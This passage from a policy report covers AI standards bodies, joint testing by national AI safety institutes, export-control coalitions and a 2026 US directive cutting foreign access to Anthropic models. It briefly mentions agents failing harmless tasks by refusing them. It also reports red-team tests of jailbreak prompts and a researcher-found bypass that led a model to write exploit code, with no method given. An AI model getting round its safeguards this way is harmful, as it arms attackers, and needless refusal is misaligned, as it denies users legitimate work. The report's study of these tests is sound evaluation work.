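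Those experts can shape drafts, but China still has one vote. Leadership posts do not show Chinese control either. According to ISO, ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, and Wael Diab will chair the committee until the end of 2027. Diab worked for Huawei when he took the post, so at the time the chair would have counted as Chinese if classified by employer, but American if classified by country.

The ITU offers better evidence for the claim that China is capturing standards. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Chinese companies had made every proposal the ITU received on surveillance technology in the previous three years, and the ITU had approved about half. Many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards because they lack the staff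 to write their own.

But Chinese companies faced little competition in that field, because Western companies mostly take their proposals elsewhere. When Huawei and its partners proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic rules, Western governments and internet engineers objected and the ITU did not take it up. In a 2023 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise argued that Washington overstated China's control of standards. Some Chinese local governments also inflate the number of proposals by paying companies to contribute to standards. China has probably gained most where democracies sent few people, which they could remedy cheaply by sending more engineers.

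### Where democracies differ

In its May 2023 standards strategy, the US government promised more research money, more training and wider participation, but left companies to lead the work. That year the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council published a shared list of 65 AI terms. These texts were easy to agree on because none of them set legal requirements for companies.

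The EU uses standards to fill in the details of its laws. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical standards to CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies made up of national standards organisations. Britain's organisation still has a vote in both bodies after Brexit. The United States has no vote, although American companies can take part through European subsidiaries.

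The Commission asked for the standards in 2023. They were due in August 2025, but in April of that year Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the breadth of the task, the limited resources of the standards bodies, and the need for agreement in one of Europe's largest and most diverse standards committees. Europe also could not simply adopt SC 42's work, because some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps an organisation manage its own risks, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation.

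In October 2025 the two bodies decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. After publication, the Commission must check each standard against the law before listing it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them, to December 2027 at the latest. Until the standards are listed, companies have to work out for themselves what the Act requires, and other coalition members have no finished text to copy.

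The US government objects to the rules themselves. In February 2025 Vice President Vance warned European leaders in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in April US diplomats opposed the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused international bodies of promoting "burdensome regulations" and of yielding to Chinese companies on facial-recognition standards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still signed the EU code, while Meta refused. Most leading developers evidently cared more about access to the European market than about their government's objections.

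### What the American withdrawals changed

In July 2025 the United States announced it would leave UNESCO, the UN agency that wrote a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 more international organisations, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. The order did not cover the ITU, and it could not cover ISO or the IEC because their American members are private bodies.

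The United States therefore lost no votes on AI standards through the withdrawals. It mainly left groups that discuss how governments should use technology, which makes it harder for democracies to agree on a position before a vote. Junhua Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, warns more broadly that national rivalry will fragment AI standards and weaken ISO and the IEC. China would then have more reason to promote its own standards through trade deals and bodies it leads.

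### The network of safety institutes

Formal standards take years to develop, while developers release new models every few months. Government institutes that test models have tried to agree on methods faster. On 21 November 2024, ten of them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its *Mission statement* (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

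The American, British and Singaporean institutes had already run a pilot to practise testing together. Each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, with the general knowledge questions in 14 languages. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledged that some of these tests were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models.

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked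 the grades. Safety in every language stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results, and protection was weakest against the trick prompts.

The third exercise tested agents, models that can use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or leaks of private information. On average, one model passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the other 23 per cent. The best score in the earlier exercise was about 99 per cent, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

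Part of the low score reflects incompetence. An agent failed if it helped a criminal, but it could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or being unable to use the tools. One model leaked private information less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspected that it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

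The grading was unreliable too. Two models acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders. With only 156 tasks per language and one run of each, a pass rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

In the third exercise, Britain led a separate part on cyberattacks, using two other models. Doubling the limit on the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed. Such faults in a country's own tests could lead it to underestimate how dangerous a model is.

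The members had unequal roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The records do not show whether the two countries chose not to. An institute that only translates and grades cannot check a result on its own, so the network has fewer independent testers than members.

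### A new name and a narrower task

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government. The new name omits the word "safety". The United States had hosted the launch and co-led the pilot, but it is not among the nine participants listed in the reports on the second and third exercises. It remained a member, and NIST (2026) said its AI centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement.

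The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still with ten members, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to define what they are measuring, check automatic grades against human ones, and score different models by the same criteria. Prompts may differ between models, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. The guide builds on a NIST draft and cites the EU's code of practice, so American and European testers can agree on methods even though their governments disagree about regulation.

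The guide does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, how models tend to behave, whether AI makes people better at dangerous tasks, or how to interpret results. These topics include much of what a government needs to know before deciding whether a model is safe to release. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents. By November 2026, the network had published no joint exercise after its third.

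Shared software may spread common methods faster than guides do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, already use Inspect, a free testing tool from Britain's institute.

### Accepting another country's results

Mutual recognition would let a developer test a model once and use the result in several countries, even if their laws differ. Under a 1998 agreement, American laboratories can test some telecommunications equipment against European rules, and vice versa. The AI Act allows similar agreements for the outside bodies that check some high-risk systems.

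Suppose Japan wanted to rely on a British test of how well an American model can attack computer networks. Both governments would have to agree on these points:

- the exact version of the model, with or without its safeguards, and which updates require a new test
- the tools, time and number of attempts the model gets
- how people check the automatic grades, and how large a margin of error is acceptable
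- who certifies that the laboratory is competent and independent of the developer
- how Japanese officials can inspect dangerous test questions without making them public

Japan would also need a rule or a purchasing requirement that the British result could satisfy. Without one, the result would be useful advice with no legal effect.

The British laboratory would also need reliable access to the model, which Britain's institute cannot compel companies to provide. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It dropped the request in October, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17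 days, which could cover the whole period between a model's completion and its release. An agreement on recognising tests would therefore need either a promise from Washington not to block access or a rule in each member's market barring developers from selling models that their chosen laboratory has not seen.

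## Keeping members from defecting

A government can agree to common control lists and tests and still fail its partners. It may free-ride, enjoying the security that others' restraint provides without giving up any sales of its own. It may hedge, keeping useful ties with both sides so that it depends on neither. Or it may defect commercially, letting its companies sell the rival what the coalition has agreed to withhold.

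A remedy for one kind of defection can make another worse. Payments, inspections and fines can all reduce commercial defection, because its motive is profit. A free-rider may start contributing if it would otherwise lose something, such as early access to new chips. But a hedger fears depending on a partner that might cut it off, and threatening to do so confirms that fear. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expected countries in the framework's second tier to respond to American limits with a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift" out of US control, without open rebellion. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO, but a fine would have no basis because nobody has shown that it sold anything it had promised to withhold.

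### Why members leave the cost to others

The economist Mancur Olson explained free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone in a group enjoys a benefit whether or not they contribute to it, each member has a reason to leave the work to others. Olson expected small groups to do better, because one member may gain enough from the benefit to provide it alone. Large groups need "selective incentives", meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member contributes.

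Olson's theory that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones gives some grounds for optimism, because only a few states supply advanced chipmaking tools. But the United States has the most to gain from its lead in AI, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would bear much of the cost of new controls.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) explains how a leading state can make others contribute. Much of the world's finance, data and production passes through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, or cut others off. In 2012, for example, the Belgian payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks under EU law and American pressure. US design software and machine parts give Washington similar power over chipmakers. But allies know Washington can use this power against them too, so they have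 a reason to hedge.

### A game with three suppliers

Suppose three states can each sell chipmaking tools to China. Withholding sales costs a state 6, in invented units that measure money and security on one scale. In the first version of the game, each state that withholds gives all three, including itself, a security benefit of 3. If all three withhold, each gains 9 in security, loses 6 and ends up with 3. A state that sells while the other two withhold gains 6 in security and loses nothing.

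Selling leaves a state 3 better off whatever the others do, because it saves 6 and loses only the 3 that the state would have gained from its own withholding. If all three states reason this way, they all sell and end up with nothing. A fine of more than 3 for selling, or a payment of more than 3 for withholding, makes withholding the better choice.

Repeated play can also remove the incentive to defect. Suppose the states play every year and all stop withholding for good once anyone sells. A defector gets 6 once and nothing afterwards, while a state that keeps withholding gets 3 a year. If that state values each year half as much as the year before, its gains are 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which total 6. It therefore gains nothing by selling if it values each year at least half as much as the one before. If a defector can sell for two years before the others notice, that threshold rises to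 71 per cent.

In a variant that changes one assumption, each state gets a benefit of 9 only if all three withhold, because any remaining seller could supply everything China wants. When all three withhold, no state gains by selling, but a state that withholds while another sells loses 6. If *p* is the probability that both others will withhold, withholding brings 9*p* − 6 on average, which is above zero when *p* is above two-thirds. If the other two decide independently, a state has to be about 82 per cent sure that each will withhold.

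| Other states that withhold | Shared benefit: withhold | Shared benefit: sell | All or nothing: withhold | All or nothing: sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

In the shared-benefit version, a state that fully trusts its partners still gains by selling, so the coalition needs payments, penalties or the prospect of long cooperation to keep it from doing so. In the all-or-nothing version, a believable guarantee is enough. The coalition could promise to repay the 6 a member loses by withholding if another member sells. Withholding would then never leave a member worse off, and if every member believed the promise, none would sell and the coalition would never have to pay.

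Neither version fits EUV machines well, because the Netherlands can deliver the whole benefit alone. If the Dutch government values that benefit at 9, it gains from restraint no matter what the other members do. Those members free-ride, and their main task is to keep the cost to the Dutch tolerable.

Immersion DUV machines are closer to the all-or-nothing version, because both ASML and Nikon sell them. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) says restrictions work only if all the allies move together, and none wants to give up the Chinese market first. The fit is imperfect because Nikon could not quickly replace ASML's output. Servicing is more like the shared-benefit version, since each company mainly services its own machines and each refusal hurts some Chinese factories.

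High-bandwidth memory fits the shared-benefit version as long as it is scarce. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron cannot quickly replace one another's supply, so each company that refuses to sell to China reduces what China gets. Refusing also costs them little while other customers will buy everything they make. If supply catches up with demand, the companies will be more tempted to sell to China, and one of them might be able to meet its needs alone. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and Micron is American, so only two governments have to agree.

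### Compensation and market access

Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies. Governments have offset the costs of sanctions in this way. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a US-led group of donors promised Egypt, Turkey and Jordan well over $10 billion. Turkey shut the Iraqi oil pipeline that crossed its territory, but Jordan, which had few other sources of oil, kept buying from Iraq. Compensation works better when the member has another supplier or customer.

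Compensation for chip controls should replace lost profit, which is much smaller than lost revenue. ASML keeps about half its revenue after the direct costs of its products and services, so losing its roughly $7 billion in annual sales to China would reduce its profit by a little under $4 billion a year until it found other buyers. Few taxpayers would want to pay that to Europe's most valuable listed company. CNAS expects growing demand for AI chips to make the loss manageable, and members could help by ordering machines early for the factories they subsidise.

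Money cannot make up for doubts about the leading member. CNAS and Park warn that America's willingness to sell AI chips to China undermines the case for allied restraint. In the all-or-nothing version, such doubts alone can push *p* below two-thirds.

Access to the American market is another reward. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, notes that Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025 in which they promised to align with American export controls and to stop their companies from "backfilling", or selling what American companies are no longer allowed to sell. Such agreements reach possible suppliers before they become important, which is cheaper than buying them out later.

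The Supreme Court's ruling against the emergency tariffs reduced the value of the tariff relief Washington could offer in return for a government's promises. Since November 2026, advanced chips sent to Malaysia have also needed a US licence. A government making such promises will want to know what protects it from future US rules.

### Monitoring and secondary sanctions

The less likely a forbidden sale is to be detected, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If inspectors catch only one such sale in four, the fine has to be above 12 to outweigh a gain of 3. CoCom learned of the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale only through an informant. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes. It also describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make companies verify that AI chips stay in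 authorised places.

Sharing licence records would help more with chipmaking tools, which are too large to smuggle easily. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand formed an "Export Enforcement Five" in 2023, but it leaves out the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose records matter most. Rogowsky recommends a "Tech Control Alliance" that would share licence data. Allen and Goldston add that allies' capacity and willingness to enforce controls matter as well as their legal powers. Toolmakers' engineers can see where a machine is and often what it makes when they service it, so a complete servicing ban would cut off a useful source of information.

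Secondary sanctions punish companies in other countries for dealing with the target. They can work fast. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from its financial system if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Banks in Turkey and China began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Turkish exports to Russia fell by roughly a third in early 2024. Traders then found smaller banks and middlemen, so the effect weakened.

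Such sanctions can also lead allies to seek lasting protection against economic coercion. In December 2019, the Swiss company Allseas stopped laying the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline within a day of an American sanctions law. Russia finished the pipeline with its own ships in 2021. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, American tariffs on metals and the threat of sanctions over the pipeline started the EU's discussion of a law against economic coercion.

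The MATCH Act is having a similar effect. Stan (2026) reports in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, would ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passed. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in its *Roundup* (2026) that ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial clauses. The dispute then reached the EU, whose trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+.

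CNAS considers this diplomatic strain justified. One good argument for this view, based on the game, is that a law binding the Netherlands and Japan on the same day would make each more confident that the other would not defect. But both must find the threat credible, and a waiver for one would undo much of the effect.

### Defending members against retaliation

China can raise the cost of restraint. Suppose it adds 2 to one state's cost of 6. In the all-or-nothing version, that state now has to be 89 per cent sure that both others will keep to the restraint, up from 67 per cent. If the three states share the extra cost equally, each has to be 74 per cent sure of the other two.

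In 2023 China threatened the Netherlands with "consequences" if it blocked exports of chip technology, Quartz reported. Rogowsky notes that Dutch officials worried about their country being the only EU member openly targeting China, and pressed for a common European approach.

In 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese", China blocked Lithuanian goods. ECFR's *Tough trade* warned that China could also press other European companies to stop trading with Lithuania. That pressure matters more than the block itself because Lithuania sold little to China directly. Taiwan bought 20,000 bottles of Lithuanian rum that could no longer go to China, and offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization in January 2022 but suspended it two years later.

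The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) created the Anti-Coercion Instrument for such cases. It defines economic coercion as applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment to make the EU or a member state take a particular decision, according to the European Parliament's *Economic coercion by third countries*. Withholding rare earths until the Dutch government dropped its chip controls would fit. The EU responds in steps:

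1. The European Commission examines the case.
2. The member states decide whether it is coercion, by a majority of at least 15 of the 27 with 65 per cent of the EU's population.
3. The EU negotiates with the other country.
4. If talks fail, it can restrict trade, exclude the country from European programmes or limit its access to public contracts, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts regulation establishing EU’s ‘anti-coercion’ tool* (2023) explains.

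The EU has never used the instrument to impose countermeasures. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, consider it powerful enough and doubt only whether governments can agree to use it. The Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO)'s *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counts 27 publicly documented cases of coercion against EU states since 2016. Even the broadest case hit only seven states, and 12 of the EU's 27 members were never hit, so the victims always needed votes from governments with little at stake. Those governments may still help, as they did when the EU agreed unanimously on sanctions against Russia.

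GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while governments keep control over countermeasures. This would remove an early chance to stall, but governments would still fear a trade war when they voted on the response.

A defence against economic coercion also involves compensating its victims. *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing a tool to cushion the effects of retaliation. The tool would need funding while governments were arguing over the next EU budget. GTPO expected the proposal in December 2026. Governments have other reasons to defect. *Trade and Economic Coercion* (IEP@BU, 2026) describes a Milan conference where speakers discussed how national governments compete for Chinese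 investment while the Commission negotiates with Beijing over raw materials.

Collective pressure can produce results. In September 2026 China promised a "resolute response" to planned European trade measures, according to AsiaOne's *China vows response if EU introduces moves targeting Chinese trade* (2026). On 9 October it agreed to limit its exports of hybrid cars to Europe. Zurstrassen and Schaupp attribute the agreement to dialogue backed by credible leverage. However, cars are much easier to negotiate over than chip controls.

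The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument protects only the EU, so Japan and South Korea cannot invoke it. In *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, the economist André Wolf recommends coordinating countermeasures with close trading partners. The EU could also use the instrument against the United States, since the MATCH Act arguably meets the instrument's definition of coercion. In *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire*, Hlaváček (2026) warns of such a conflict over new American sanctions legislation.

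As a cheaper first step, members could promise not to take over the sales a partner loses when another country punishes it. When China blocked Australian coal in 2020, American mines sold China much more coal.

### Signs of a failing coalition

Licence exceptions are visible early because officials have to approve them. Some keep a coalition together, as when the EU exempted pipeline oil from its embargo on Russia in 2022 so that Hungary would accept the rest of the embargo. Exceptions are more worrying when a government grants them alone and profits from them, as when the US government approved sales of two models of AI chip to China in August 2025 in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

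A jump in the target country's imports between the announcement of a control and its start date suggests stockpiling. The exporting government's response is better evidence of its commitment than the jump itself. In late 2023, the Dutch government partly revoked ASML's licence to ship certain DUV machines to China, shortly before new rules would have stopped the sales.

Rerouted sales show up in trade statistics as a sudden rise in exports to a nearby country. EU exports to Kyrgyzstan rose roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2023, far more than demand in its small economy could account for, while direct exports to Russia fell. The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan responded with a common list of about 50 categories of goods that Russia needed for weapons, so that their customs officers watched for the same items. An equivalent list for chipmaking would have to include spare parts, which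 are much easier to reroute than whole machines.

Subsidiaries and former subsidiaries are harder to spot. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business, including research teams and design expertise, to a consortium backed by the Chinese state. The United States did not put Honor on its Entity List, so Honor escaped the controls on Huawei. Even the ownership rule that set off the Nexperia crisis would not have covered a business in which an Entity List company kept only a 49 per cent stake. Under American guidance of May 2026, licence requirements for advanced computing exports can apply to Chinese-headquartered companies even outside China. Coalition members that check only the delivery address will miss these buyers.

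## When the United States acts alone

Inspections and fines can keep a Dutch or Korean company from selling to China, but they don't restrain the United States, the coalition's strongest member. Since the start of 2025, the United States has changed the terms on which it works with allies several times, usually without consulting them. The sharpest change came in June 2026, when it barred allies' citizens from using Anthropic's two most capable AI models for 18 days.

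### Tariffs, digital rules and Greenland

In April 2025 President Trump declared US trade deficits a national emergency and announced tariffs of 20 per cent on the EU, 24 per cent on Japan, 25 per cent on South Korea and 32 per cent on Taiwan. He later cut these rates in return for promises of investment and purchases. The EU accepted 15 per cent that July. In a joint statement the next month, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to bring its technology security rules into line with American ones. The tariffs thus produced, on paper, some of the alignment that the Trade and Technology Council had not achieved in three years of meetings.

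In August 2025 Trump also threatened a tariff of about 100 per cent on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that built factories in the United States, because he wanted chipmaking to return to America. Much of Taiwan's and South Korea's influence in any AI coalition comes from their chip industries, so he was asking them to give up some of that influence in exchange for tariff relief. Both negotiated, and Taiwan's deal of January 2026 grants tariff-free allowances in return for building factories in the United States.

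Later that August Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips against countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, saying their laws discriminated against these companies. Canada had already dropped its digital services tax in June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain has kept its tax. The EU kept its digital laws and in December fined Elon Musk's X €120 million. The United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entering the country. The Commission's proposal to postpone most of the AI Act's high-risk rules looks like a concession to Washington, but European companies had asked for a delay too, and the technical standards were late.

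In January 2026 Trump said the United States needed Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, for its security. He threatened tariffs of 10 per cent, rising to 25 per cent in June, on eight European countries that had sent troops there, including Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. The European Parliament stopped work on approving the trade deal, and EU governments discussed €93 billion of retaliatory tariffs. Trump withdrew the threat four days after making it. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, so European unity may have been only part of the reason.

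During those four days, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition". He urged middle powers to act together. On AI, he said, Canada would work with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between hegemons and the companies that own the largest data centres.

### American chips for China

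In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. It reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack" and that China would not get even America's third-best chips. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's processing power, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government.

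The United States can reasonably argue for selling chips to China while asking allies to withhold chipmaking tools. A chip provides a fixed amount of compute and goes out of date within a few years, whereas a lithography machine can make chips for a decade or more. Selling American chips may also take customers from Huawei. But Chinese developers can train models on H200s immediately.

The division of costs is harder to defend. Nvidia regains Chinese customers and the US Treasury takes a share of the revenue, while ASML and Tokyo Electron lose sales without compensation. The Netherlands and Japan have kept their controls anyway, which suggests that they restrict chipmaking tools partly for their own reasons.

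### The scramble for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from general sale for fear that hackers would exploit it. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company let selected organisations use the model to repair their systems first. All 12 of its closest launch partners were headquartered in the United States, according to *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026), the Shopifreaks newsletter's summary of Politico's reporting. Politico contacted eight European national cyber agencies. Only Germany's was talking to Anthropic, and it had not tested the model, though Britain's AI Security Institute had.

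Other allies sought access separately. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive promising British financial institutions the model within days. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that banks elsewhere in Europe would soon follow, and that the head of Germany's central bank had called for equal access. Eight weeks later, no European bank had the model, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026).

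Washington was already limiting access informally. Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to its Mythos model, for a total of around 120 organisations, and the White House objected on security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Accounts differ on what the EU lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the users that the directive cut off, but also describes ENISA as still in talks a few days earlier. Reuters found the EU still seeking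 access on 16 June, so the offer was probably withdrawn before EU staff had started using Mythos.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. The company received a letter from Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June.

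The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such notices take effect immediately, without a public rule. The department has often sent them to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one covered every "foreign person" worldwide, meaning roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A British engineer in San Francisco on a work visa could not use the models, but a colleague from Britain with a green card could. The order made no exception for the Five Eyes countries or for Anthropic's own staff.

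The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how that regulation justifies a ban covering Canadians.

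The harder legal question is whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares those answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access.

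On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later. Even if the directive was unlawful, a lawsuit would have done little for allied users, because such a letter takes effect the same day and a court takes much longer to rule.

### Why Washington acted

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor. They had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw.

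The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit code.

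Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but other evidence supports its account. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that the company's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some officials later considered the document behind the decision misleading. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from allied users protected very little. Officials did not have those test results on 12 June, so the decision to act that day is easier to defend than the government's conduct over the next 18 days.

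Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that Washington did not aim the directive at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. They turned to export controls because no other law let them stop it immediately, and export controls apply to foreigners. This convincingly explains the government's action on 12 June, but not its decision on 26 June to let only American organisations have Mythos 5 back.

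| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Listed American organisations, with foreign partners still under discussion |

From 26 June, a French engineer at an American company on the US government's list could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws, but France's own cyber agency could not. By then the government had shown that it could approve foreigners, so it chose to leave allied agencies off the list.

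To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised US agencies earlier access to future models, along with more staff and computing power for joint testing. It made no equivalent promise to allied governments.

### What allies said and what they did

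Carney said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this", according to Fortune (2026). ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group* reports that three days later, at the G7 summit in Évian, he agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Amodei had proposed such a coalition at the summit, and it would include "structured access" to frontier models.

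French President Macron called the directive "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the fact that Washington now recognised the dangers of frontier models. Newsday (2026) reports that he asked Trump not to reserve such models for Americans and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Britain asked for an exemption and had "zero chance" of getting one, according to a source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

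Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, spoke of "another wake-up call". But the EU as a whole avoided making a fuss and pressed for closer cooperation, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June, while European users still had neither model. The Netherlands also joined that month.

These governments were not necessarily being inconsistent when they signed the declaration despite their anger. They did not yet have a substitute for the best American models, so staying close to Washington was the quickest way to recover access. The declaration also committed them to very little. Their anger suggests that they would act differently if they had an alternative.

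### Has trust fallen?

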